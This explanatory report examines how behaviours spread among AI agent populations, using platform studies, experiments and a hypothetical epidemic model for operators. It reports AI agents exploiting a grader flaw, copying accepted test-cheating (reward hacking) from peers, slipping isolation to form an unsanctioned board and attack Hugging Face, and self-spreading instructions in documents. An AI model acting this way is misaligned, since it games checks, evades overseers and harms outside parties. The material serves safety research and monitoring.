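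Copies of a model share their weights, and often their instructions and task, so they can easily reach the same behaviour independently. On a social network, connected agents may also behave alike because similar agents tend to connect (homophily). The sign of contagion is that exposed agents adopt a behaviour at a higher rate than comparable unexposed agents. In the example, the rate is 5% an hour both before and after exposure.

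### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai resembles the social network X, but every account is a language-model agent. A person can write a short backstory for an agent, and the platform then runs it. The agent has a memory of its past posts and chooses whether to post, reply, search, like or follow. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts written by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024.

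To measure similarity, Hashemi and Macy converted each post into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists for each agent, and compared the averages. Agents in the same community of the follow network were 1.22 times as similar to one another as to random agents outside it. Influence could have caused this, so they also looked at when one agent began to follow another. Agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents, so some of the similarity existed before the connection.

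They then looked for influence by tracking whether connected agents became more similar as their connection aged. Similarity grew about sixfold in a year. It also grew among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so matching backstories can't fully explain the increase.

Hashemi and Macy reasonably describe this as consistent with social influence, but the growth is strong evidence of influence only if unconnected agents converged less. Agents' posts moved away from their backstories over time, and if they were all drifting towards the underlying model's default style, even unconnected agents would have become more alike. Follows are also only a rough guide to exposure, because agents could find posts through searches and lists of trending topics.

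Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, separated influence from shared causes more carefully. They used about 1.5 million original posts by 20,000 agents on the same platform. A language model scored each agent's posts every week from 0 for masculine-coded language to 100 for feminine-coded language. This is a style of writing, not a value, but the method would work for any trait that researchers can score weekly. Their equation for influence was

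change in score = φ × (own score last week) + γ × (average score last week of the agents it follows) + α + τ + error

Here γ measures influence, α is a constant for each agent, and τ is a constant for each week that removes anything affecting all agents equally in that week.

That correction matters because the platform changed its underlying models around July 2023, about ten weeks after the data begin. It may not be enough, since the agents ran on several model variants. If a change affected only some variants, and agents tended to follow others on the same variant, the result would still look like influence.

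The estimates of γ were close to zero or not significant in the early months, significantly positive in weeks 33 to 48, and uncertain after that. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation between two agents' scores reduced the odds of a new follow by 17.5%, but in weeks 17 to 32 agents were slightly more likely to follow agents unlike themselves. A simulation with a fixed strength of influence and a fixed preference for similar contacts would not reproduce these changes.

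### Moltbook and its human operators

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days its agents appeared to have founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity. But the site let people post as any agent, and about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. Researchers had to work out which posts came from agents acting on their own before they could study how ideas spread there.

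In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from those prompted by humans. The software behind most agents woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person could prompt an agent at any moment. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 5 hours give a ratio of about 0.1, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 15 hours give about 1.3. Li treated ratios below 0.5 as signs of an autonomous agent and ratios above 1 as signs of human prompting.

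The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li traced six of the site's viral phenomena to their origins, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

A shutdown of about 44 hours provided a check, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The overall figure is lower than the 54.8% figure apparently because it covers a different set of agents. The result fits Li's interpretation, but it shows only that attentive owners reconnected their agents sooner, not that they wrote the posts. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional content and the characteristics of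 the owner's account, had no significant association with timing.

The shutdown could also distort the ratio. An agent with ten gaps of 4 hours and one of 48 hours would score about 1.6 and look human-influenced, unless the calculation left out the long gap. The percentages are best read as rough estimates.

There is little evidence that Moltbook's agents influenced one another much. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) measured whether an agent's later posts moved towards a post on which it had commented. On average they didn't, and agents were as likely to move away from the post as towards it. The paper attributes any remaining similarity to shared timing, such as two agents reacting to the same news. An average of zero doesn't rule out a few real conversions, but a model of this site should make them rare. Papadopoulos and colleagues also failed to spread ideas through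 posts alone on a local copy of such a network.

Shared causes were easy to see. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that strict changes to the agents' instructions altered their behaviour overnight, including how much they posted and how often they upvoted. Their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary, which the paper attributes to the underlying models, stayed the same.

### An exploit among 100 mathematics agents

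The Google DeepMind record is shorter but shows a behaviour being passed on much more directly. Clark summarises the original paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* by Paglieri and colleagues, in *Import AI 472*. 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro shared 71 mathematics problems, and their system prompt forbade any attempt to bypass verification. The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a library that automatically received every accepted solution.

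After 57 minutes the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then discovered a flaw in the automatic grader, and over the next 27 minutes the group "solved" the other 34. Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents by their response:

| Response | Agents |
|---|---|
| Used the exploit | 9 |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5 |
| Refused and objected | 24 |
| Never noticed it | 62 |

Only 14 agents cheated, and more agents than that objected. A simulation that recorded only whether each agent cheated would not distinguish the objectors from agents that had never heard of the exploit, and would leave out the objectors' attempts to stop it.

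One agent tried to stop the cheating by warning others privately, filing bug reports and stopping work in protest. Another complained on the public board, and a third asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit. Some agents proposed repairs to the grader, including a few that had used the exploit themselves. The cheating continued because nobody was monitoring the reports and agents could not remove dishonest solutions from the library.

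Contact clearly played a part, since some agents saw dishonest solutions in the library and concluded that the threatened penalty was a bluff. But cheating also shrank the shared pool of problems. Each problem disappeared once it was solved, so honest agents lost work they had already done, and this competition helped persuade the hesitant ones to cheat. An agent might have responded in the same way to a shrinking pool even if it had never seen any cheating.

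The cheating also stopped because the problems ran out, so the final share of 14%, from a single run, is weak evidence of how many agents would eventually have joined.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of computer-security skills. It meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to communicate and went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focuses on 7 to 13 July.

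About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The board had posts from 53 agents in its first three hours and 76 in its first six. On 11 July, after one agent announced a breakthrough, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' recorded reasoning. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they wanted to learn how the test scored answers. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the group's research would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

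Influence on the board was very uneven. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 sampled agents had received assignments that could be traced back to it. A simulation that gave every agent equal influence would miss this.

In this record, agents both copied an idea and came up with it independently. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created one, apparently without knowing about the first. Another mailbox appeared about eight hours after that, and within minutes a different agent inspected it and explicitly copied the idea. Judging only by a count of mailboxes over time, the idea would have seemed to spread continuously from the first one.

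The boards probably had several independent origins too. OpenAI said it had erased an earlier board on 6 July, but agents set up a new one within a day of the restart. A few hours later, an agent that didn't know about that board created the main one. Clark also describes a separate case in mid-June, when agents that said they were OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German wiki. Training might explain why this kept happening, since OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings and some had used such boards during training since May. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

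The rapid shift on 11 July is harder to explain without communication, because hundreds of agents switched from other projects to the attack within hours of the announcement. But the announcement probably spread a goal more than a value. The agents on the board already wanted to cheat the test, and the announcement gave them a promising way to do it.

Several features of the record make it difficult to estimate rates of spread:

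- The transcripts cover only agents that had used the board. There is no comparison group of agents with the same tasks and no access to it.
- The agents that found the board were often already looking for ways to cheat, so they were not a random sample of those OpenAI launched.
- OpenAI launched further groups of agents on 10 and 11 July, which accounts for some of the growth in participation.
- Many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. An epidemic model could mistake this for recovery.

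The investigators also had limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, so they couldn't repeat the situation with one thing changed. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

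Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model also ran the other 5% of the agents, and it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. The counts are probably more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted as they did.

### Data that would separate the explanations

None of the four records includes a randomly chosen group of agents that had no contact with the others. This comparison is unusually easy with AI agents, because a researcher can give identical copies the same task and change only what they see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments of this kind with 20,111 agents.

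Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code just to pass that test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Some agents also saw a record of their teammates' work in which one or more cheating solutions were labeled "accepted". The table shows how many agents cheated.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
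|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first column shows how much of the cheating in the second would have occurred without exposure, and so can't be attributed to contagion. For gpt-5.6-luna, this is 44 of the 96 percentage points, so exposure accounts for only about half. For gpt-4.1, exposure accounts for about 90%. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

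Vaid also traced much of the independent cheating to one sentence in the agents' instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents working in teams did.

Seeing other agents' work can lead an agent to cheat even if none of the others cheated. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. This could also happen in a large deployment, where agents might give up on a rule after watching others fail by following it.

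Vaid then placed agents in networks of 256, each with one agent that always cheated. No label showed whether the system had accepted a cheat. On one problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison, because after the first round, events during the run determined which agents had cheating neighbours. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so whether a behaviour persists in the same network can depend on the task.

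Warnings worked well if they came early enough. When agents could see one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. This may help explain why the objectors in the DeepMind experiment failed, since the library contained only accepted solutions.

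These experiments measured a behaviour, and it is unclear whether a lasting value spread with it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% compared with 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation. The experiments also covered only programming tasks, and most used a single model.

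For a deployed population, the most basic data that would help separate contagion from shared causes is a log of when each agent first read about a behaviour and when it first acted on it. A list of links between agents is not enough. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) points out that in human networks, having more active contacts also makes a person more likely to see the content at all, which can look like reinforcement.

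An operator would also need to isolate some agents with the same model, instructions and task as the others, and record how often they adopt the behaviour. That rate estimates origination, in Wu and colleagues' sense, and a modeller needs it before fitting any rate of spread. The isolated agents should start at the same time as the rest, so that a model update or a new system prompt reaches both groups together.

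Finally, the operator could randomise contact, for example by sending a colleague's message to some agents, chosen at random, and delaying it for the others. If the recipients adopt the behaviour sooner, the message caused the difference. If agents can pass the message on within a team, the operator has to randomise whole teams, because otherwise the agents meant to wait will soon receive it too.

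## A worked model of value spread among deployed AI agents

Randomised contact can show whether a value spreads among an operator's agents, but only once the agents are running. A model can give a rough answer earlier. The model below is illustrative, and its numbers are hypothetical unless a source is named. One of a company's 1,000 AI agents has come to put speed before caution, and the company wants to know whether this preference will spread.

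### The agents and their sessions

Each agent's state consists of its model family, a carrier and a strength. The model family determines how readily the agent adopts the value. The carrier is where the agent holds the value, which can be its context, its memory file or its weights. The strength is 1 for the original value and 0 for no trace of it.

The agents work in sessions, and events happen in this order:

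1. Contact: each agent messages four others, chosen at random. Agents that hold the value argue for it.
2. Adoption: an agent without the value adopts it with probability 0.1 for each such message. At first the value is only in its context.
3. Writing to memory: a new adopter writes the value in its memory file with probability 0.6.
4. Context reset: all contexts are now empty, so adopters that wrote nothing lose the value. The others read their notes when the next session starts.
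5. Correction: a reviewer checks the agents that began the session with a note, and deletes each note with probability 0.2.
6. Replacement: every few months, the company moves all its agents to a new release of the model.

Each retelling keeps 90% of the value's strength, so less than half is left after seven retellings. Strength doesn't affect the chance of adoption in this model, because agents in the relay chains run by Papadopoulos and colleagues sometimes passed on a diluted idea as successfully as the original. The counts below therefore include agents that hold only a weak version of the value.

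### From one adopter to an outbreak

A note lasts for 1/0.2 = 5 sessions on average. Since only 60% of adopters write one, the average adopter passes the value on for three sessions. The reproduction number is then

4 contacts per session × 0.1 adoption probability × 3 active sessions = 1.2

Wu and colleagues use the same product, but combine the first and last terms into the number of handovers an agent makes before it recovers or someone isolates it.

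A reproduction number of 1.2 means slow growth. If 100 agents have notes, they convert about 40 others in a session, and 24 of those write notes of their own, while the reviewer deletes 20 of the old notes. The total rises to 104, so it grows by 4% per session and doubles about every 18 sessions. Growth slows as more messages reach agents that already hold the value, and the share of agents with notes levels off at about 14%.

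Most single seeds never get that far. If the number of converts per adopter follows a Poisson distribution, the probability d that a seed's whole line of converts dies out satisfies

d = e^(−1.2(1 − d))

which gives 69%. In this model the true figure is higher, because converts are spread less evenly than a Poisson distribution implies. 40% of adopters write no note and convert nobody, while 8% stay active for ten sessions or more. Solving the corresponding equation for this distribution gives 89%. If the first agent already has the value in its memory file, the figure is 81%.

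Cutting the adoption probability to 0.02, perhaps by adding a warning to the agents' instructions, reduces the reproduction number to 0.24. The value then reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.24), or about 1.3 agents, including the first.

The arithmetic also shows why a partial clean-up may fail. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an operator might have to reset most of the affected agents at once, because any that remain can convert the others again. In this model, the value dies out 81% of the time if the company misses one note, but only 12% of the time if it misses ten.

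The result is very sensitive to the correction rate. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks, projects their long-term spread by assuming that operators clear 5% of affected agents per cycle. This rate represents occasional manual oversight, but the study did not measure it. Lowering the correction rate in this model from 20% to 5% raises the reproduction number from 1.2 to 4.8 and the long-run share of agents with notes from 14% to 76%. *AgentWorm* concludes that more frequent clean-up alone can't prevent large-scale spread. In this model, clean-up alone can prevent it if the reviewer deletes more than 24% of notes per session, so the conclusion depends on how fast the value spreads and how much correction is feasible.

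### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the rest of the model as it was.

| Assumption | Outcome for a single seed | Long-run share of agents with the value |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Dies out 89% of the time | 14% if it takes hold |
| Adoption needs two contacts | Always dies out | 63% if more than about 67 agents start with it |
| One permanent post on a shared board replaces messages | Persists while the post remains | 23% |
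| Two model families, evenly mixed | Dies out 89% of the time | 9% if it takes hold |
| A new release has the value in its weights | No seed needed | 100% |

In the second row, an agent adopts the value with probability 0.8 if it hears from two or more holders in the same session, and never if it hears from only one. If about 67 agents hold the value at the start, new notes roughly balance deletions, and with more than that the value spreads to most of the population. The company could therefore see dozens of isolated cases disappear and wrongly conclude that the value can't spread.

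*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) modeled how firms adopt digital technology and found a similar threshold. When adoption needed reinforcement, it spread widely only if there were enough early adopters and they were placed close together or at points linking different parts of the network.

The threshold also depends on how long agents remember messages. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) describes a general model of contagion in which exposures add up over a window of recent contacts. If 1% of the company's agents hold the value, another agent has a 0.08% chance of receiving at least two messages from holders in one session, but a 6% chance over ten sessions. Agents that keep notes of earlier messages could therefore sustain a value that would die out among agents that don't.

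A shared board doesn't necessarily help a value spread. If each of the 1,000 agents writes one post per session and reads four at random, the average post has four readers, and the reproduction number is still 1.2. The third row assumes that a single post stays at the top of the board and everyone reads it. In the first session, about 100 agents adopt the value and 60 of them write it down. With an adoption probability of 0.02, the value would die out under pairwise contact, but the post keeps it in about 6% of agents. Deleting the agents' notes doesn't eliminate the value, because agents keep reading the post and writing new ones.

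*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that stored text can restart spread. In its simulations, AI assistants worked for different people and never messaged one another, but their users exchanged documents. One assistant read a document containing a self-spreading instruction without adopting it, but three others adopted it when they later read the same document. Those three and the agents infected through them accounted for 25 of the 28 infections in that run. In another run, one line of infections stopped for 23 time steps and then resumed. In a model that tracks only agents, it would have appeared extinct during the pause.

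In the fourth row, half the agents belong to a family with an adoption probability of 0.18 and half to a family with 0.02. The average is still 0.1, so with random contact the reproduction number remains 1.2. But the value levels off at about 16% of the first family and 2% of the second, because the susceptible agents soon run out.

The result changes if agents mostly contact their own family. Wu and colleagues handle this with a matrix whose entries give the number of agents in each family that one adopter from each family converts. Its largest eigenvalue is the reproduction number, the factor by which each generation of converts grows once the mix of families has settled. If 90% of contacts are within a family, the matrix is

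| | Converts in the first family | Converts in the second family |
|---|---|---|
| One adopter in the first family | 1.944 | 0.024 |
| One adopter in the second family | 0.216 | 0.216 |

and the reproduction number rises to 1.95. Giving each model its own teams could therefore protect the resistant family while making an outbreak in the other more likely.

A new release can make all of this irrelevant. If training has given the new model the value, all 1,000 agents hold it at once, and the reviewer finds nothing because there are no notes. A release can also reduce the number of agents with notes. If the new model has an adoption probability of 0.02 and the agents keep their memory files, that number falls by about 15% per session, taking about 17 sessions to drop from 142 to fewer than ten. During that time, the new model still acts on notes that the old one wrote.

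### Which numbers exist

Researchers have measured some of the model's parameters in experiments, but none of the values below comes from a representative sample of deployed agents.

| Parameter | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption after one meeting | Measured for certain models and messages | Papadopoulos and colleagues: 17% to 61%, depending on where the sender stored the message |
| Effect of several contacts | Measured for two small models | Banerjee and Moghaddas: S-shaped adoption curves |
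| Passing on an idea held in memory | Measured for one model | *Share-Borne AI Virus*: agents left it out of 32% to 65% of the documents they wrote |
| How often the value first appears by itself | Bounded | Wu and colleagues: harm in at most 1 of 20 normal tasks for each of four models |
| Number of contacts | Bounded by which agents can reach one another | Wu and colleagues: audit of public test systems |
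| Correction rate | Unknown | *AgentWorm* assumes 5% per cycle |
| Whether a new release keeps the value | Unknown | None |

Most measured adoption probabilities are far above the 0.1 in this model, but substituting them directly would be a mistake because they come from long conversations and messages tuned to spread. An ordinary remark about working faster would probably persuade far fewer agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* estimated reproduction numbers of 1.3 to 2.1, but these also describe deliberately designed attacks.

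For the same reason, a failed attempt to spread an idea sets only a loose upper bound on a model's susceptibility. Reaching the attack's target success rate took 109 trial runs against one model and 4,002 against another. A tester who stopped after a few hundred runs might have judged the second model immune.

The rate at which a value first appears is hard to bound because it may be very low. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in 10,000 decisions, a tester would need about 30,000 independent decisions in which the value never appeared. The bound would still apply only to the kinds of task tested.

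An operator can find an upper limit on contacts between agents by checking which ones can exchange information. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups for testing AI agents and found that separate tasks weren't always isolated from each other. With one tool's default settings, two supposedly separate environments shared a network, and the researchers could create new markers in one and read them from the other. Another tool gave each project its own network, and the same kind of transfer failed. Fewer agents may influence each other than the check suggests, because some may never discover or use the connection.

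The least certain parameters are also among the most important. Until someone measures contact, recovery and onward spread together in a deployed system, a modeller has to run the model with a wide range of correction rates and report how the outcome changes.

### Testing a model before release

One proposal is to plant ideas in populations of AI agents before a model's release and watch which ones spread. The agents would do realistic work, such as running a business, reviewing research or posting on a copy of a social network. During a normal run, one or more of them would introduce a phrase, a political position or a way of framing a problem. If false or antisocial ideas spread, that would count against releasing the model. True or well-meant ideas would also need watching, since they could become dogma.

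In the worked model, a seed planted in one agent's memory file dies out 81% of the time, so testers would need 15 separate runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one take hold. One short run could hardly distinguish a value that spreads from one that fades, because the ranges of outcomes overlap so much. If ten agents start with notes, the average after ten sessions is 15 with a standard deviation of 8 when the reproduction number is 1.2, and 8 with a standard deviation of 5 when it is 0.9. Testers should also vary the number of seeds, because a value that needs two contacts will never spread from one agent.

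Measuring each step separately first would be cheaper. The company could estimate an adoption probability of 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.01 by exposing 1,000 fresh agents to one message each. It could then calculate how much correction it needs. If the adoption probability is 0.1, the reviewer has to delete more than 24% of notes per session, but if it is 0.02, deleting 5% is just enough. To check whether its reviewer is that good, the company could plant harmless notes and count how many the reviewer finds.

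The population test would then check the model's predictions. Wu and colleagues recommend varying the contact network, the starting agent and the recipients' defences, and recording what each session read and what it did next. The company should write down its forecast before the test and include populations without a planted idea.

Several results would count against the model. If the value became just as common in the unseeded populations, the agents would be adopting it for some shared reason. If it returned after every note was gone, the model would be missing a carrier, such as a shared document. A steady rate of early adoption would also count against the model, which predicts that the number of new adopters will rise in proportion to the number of holders. In the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the attack reached new agents at a roughly steady rate, about one every two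 time steps, which the paper attributes to how seldom agents exchanged documents. A company that saw the same pattern would need to replace the model's random contact with its agents' actual work schedule.

In *Interactive Alignment*, a failed prediction helped Chassang (2026) improve a model. He simulated 100 farms run by language-model agents that traded barley and hops to make beer, then divided the beer between humans and their own expansion. In each round, 40 farms closed, and the farms that had invested most in expansion were the most likely to replace them and pass on their written principles. The agents also revised their principles after every round.

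Chassang's first mathematical model assumed a very large population and a single small disturbance. It predicted that sharing with humans would last if agents traded only with partners that shared and enforced the same rule. In the simulation, this rule slowed the decline, but humans still received only about 6% of the beer in the last 20 rounds.

He then modelled a finite population in which principles kept changing. In a group of ten that gives half its beer to humans, his formulas imply a 2.6% chance that one selfish newcomer eventually takes over. A single sharer has only a 0.005% chance of taking over a selfish group, because it gives away beer and refuses most trades. This suggested that agents should share and enforce the rule only when they are a large enough majority. When Chassang simulated agents with this more flexible principle, sharing stayed higher and lasted longer than under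 the other rules he tested. The speed of the changes is a poor guide to real deployments, because he set high rates of replacement and revision to keep the simulations affordable.

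## Limits on what the simulations can show

Chassang checked his equations against a simulation he had also designed. That can expose a mistake in the equations, but it can't show whether the simulation resembles any real population of AI agents. Showing that requires calibration and validation. Both come after verification, which means checking that the code matches the model's description.

### Three checks on one model

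Programming errors in a simulation can go unnoticed. In the worked model of 1,000 company agents, suppose a programmer makes every adopter spread the value for exactly three sessions, instead of letting chance decide which agents write notes and when the reviewer deletes them. The reproduction number is still 1.2, so the program looks correct, but 66% of single seeds die out instead of the 89% implied by the model's description. A modeller can catch this error by comparing the output with a formula, and can catch cruder ones by testing extreme settings. For example, no agent should adopt the value if the adoption probability is zero. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) note in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that some published findings from older agent-based models turned out to be software bugs.

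A program can pass verification with invented numbers, as the worked model would. The company could calibrate the model by replacing the adoption probability of 0.1 with a rate measured in its own agents. Even then, it might leave out something important, such as a shared document that reintroduces the value. To validate the model, the company could forecast how many agents in another department will hold the value, then check that department's records.

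How accurate a forecast must be depends on its purpose. A model might reliably predict whether a value dies out under weekly clean-ups but be useless for predicting how many agents will hold it next Friday.

### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. The simplest version changes one input at a time, which can miss effects that appear only when several inputs change together. If the adoption probability in the worked model were 0.04, the reproduction number would be 4 × 0.04 × 3 = 0.48. Doubling the number of contacts raises it to 0.96, and so does halving the reviewer's deletion rate, because notes then last twice as long. The value still dies out after either change alone, but after both the reproduction number is 1.92 and the value can spread widely.

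Testing every combination of input settings can quickly become expensive. Six inputs with five settings each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, which is manageable for a model with simple rules. But Larooij and Törnberg calculate that 100 agents run by live language models, with ten interactions per step, would make 100,000 calls in 100 steps. At OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025, with 100 input tokens and 100 output tokens per call, a run would cost about $5, so running every combination once would cost about $78,000.

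The wording and layout of a prompt can also affect the results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Every agent's prompt described a strategic player who wanted the highest payoff. Agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bullet list than when it was a paragraph with the same content. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the prompt presented the earlier rounds had little effect. It would have been hard to predict which of these details mattered, or for which model.

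A simulation's result can change without the simulation being at fault. Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 agents discussing AI regulation on a social network. When the starting network linked slightly more agents who agreed, the share of interactions between agents on the same side rose from 46% to 54%. Real networks can vary in this way, so the result helps define where a claim about echo chambers holds. By contrast, a result that depends on the use of bullet points probably reflects how the simulation was set up.

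### Describing a model so that others can rebuild it

Other researchers can repeat such tests only if they know what the model contains. The ODD protocol is a standard outline for describing agent-based models, which Volker Grimm and colleagues, mostly ecologists, published in 2006 and later revised. Its name stands for its three parts:

- **Overview** gives the model's purpose, its agents and their variables, and the order of events in each step.
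- **Design concepts** explains choices such as what agents can perceive, how they interact and what the model leaves to chance.
- **Details** gives the starting state, any outside data and the full rule for each process.

A description of a simulation should state the order of events, because that alone can decide the outcome, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma on a grid. If the simulation uses live language models, the description should also include the exact model versions, all prompts, the temperature, the memory format, the available tools and the instructions to any AI judge. Even a complete description doesn't make a simulation accurate, and it may not allow an exact repetition, because a provider can withdraw a model.

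### Why several rules can fit one record

Suppose a company has this record of a preference for speed over caution among its agents. The figures are invented.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents with the preference | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Share of the other agents that adopt it by the next week | 17% | 33% | 50% | 60% | – |

At least three rules reproduce the adoption curve exactly. The first is contagion, in which an agent's chance of adopting the preference in a given week is 2s/(1 + 2s), where s is the share of agents that already have it. In the second, the operator tightens deadlines every week, and each remaining agent's chance of giving in rises from 17% to 60% whatever the others do. The third involves no chance. The agents tolerate different amounts of pressure, so 10% give in at the first deadline, another 15% at the second, and so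 on.

The company could separate contagion from the other two rules by halving contact between agents after the first week. If this had the same effect as halving s, contagion would predict a share of 18% in week 2, while the other rules would still predict 25%. Knowing which rule applies matters because reducing contact would slow the change only under contagion, while relaxing deadlines would help only under the other two. A closer fit to the original record can't settle the question, as the CoevolveSim surrogates showed.

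### The 2025 review and the answers to it

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate human social behaviour. They considered whether each study's checks matched its purpose, drew on human data or established experiments, and covered several runs. Twenty-two studies relied mainly on subjective checks, such as whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable, and 15 of those used no other kind. Some studies used another language model as the judge. About half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, but the comparison often did not match the study's purpose. Realistic posts, for instance, are poor evidence that a simulation can predict how a change to a social media feed affects what people share.

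Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models have probably been trained on many of the studies that researchers try to reproduce in simulations. A simulated crowd might therefore repeat a published finding instead of generating it through interaction. They conclude that simulations built on language models may be harder to validate than older agent-based models.

This is a strong criticism of the field as it stood in early 2025, though only one person classified the studies. The counts don't apply directly to research on AI agents, because the review excluded studies that weren't meant to model people.

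Later papers have responded in different ways. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model can predict how a particular person would respond to a post. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) applies an established procedure for verification and validation, and adds checks that the language-model actors behave coherently. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) points out that researchers often treat a whole simulation as validated once they have shown that individual agents are believable.

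Ye and colleagues argue that realistic results aren't enough, because they may still depend on an arbitrary choice of prompt. One objection is that every research method is sensitive to such choices. They reply that other fields have routines for handling this, while language-model simulation largely doesn't. Another objection is that thorough testing costs too much. They answer that a study meant only to suggest hypotheses needs fewer tests than one meant to guide policy, which is reasonable as long as readers don't later treat the hypotheses as forecasts.

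### Agents that never held their assigned values

A simulation of how values change should start with agents that hold the intended values. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested whether agents did, using 1,238 agents modelled on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and priorities. Each agent's prompt gave it a position on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from concern with security ("survival") to self-expression. The agents then talked in pairs about topics such as retirement ages. Each had about six conversations and kept summaries of them. A language model judged every agent's values in its first two conversations and over its whole history.

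| Model | Failed at the start, lenient scoring | Failed at the start, strict scoring | Changed later, lenient scoring | Changed later, strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.5% | 55.8% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 55.4% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 62.9% | 67.9% | 2.4% | 6.4% |

Lenient scoring, unlike strict scoring, accepted a balanced position as compatible with either end of a scale. Even under lenient scoring, nearly half of the GPT-4o agents failed to express their assigned values from the outset. In every other count, more than half of the agents failed.

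If a study compared only assigned and final values, most of this would look like drift. Suppose 100 agents receive a value in their prompts, 45 express it at the start and 43 express it at the end. The comparison would show 57 losses, although the net loss during the run was two. In the simulations by Atif and colleagues, the share of Gemini agents that combined traditional and survival values was 10.3% by assignment and 37.2% at the end. Judging by their figures for later change, most of that difference was there from the start, although they suggest that repeated interaction distorts the mix of values.

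The study probably understates how much agents' values changed after the first two conversations. The judge rated those two conversations and the whole history, which included them, in a single answer, so the two ratings were likely to agree. The prompt also told agents that values are deeply ingrained and take time to change.

Other parts of the prompt caused some of the initial failure. In a smaller test with 82 agents, Atif and colleagues removed details such as age, country and occupation. Under strict scoring, the failure rate was then only 29% for GPT-4o and 32% for Gemini, but still 61% for Gemma. In the main study, agents told to be persuasive were also more likely to fail.

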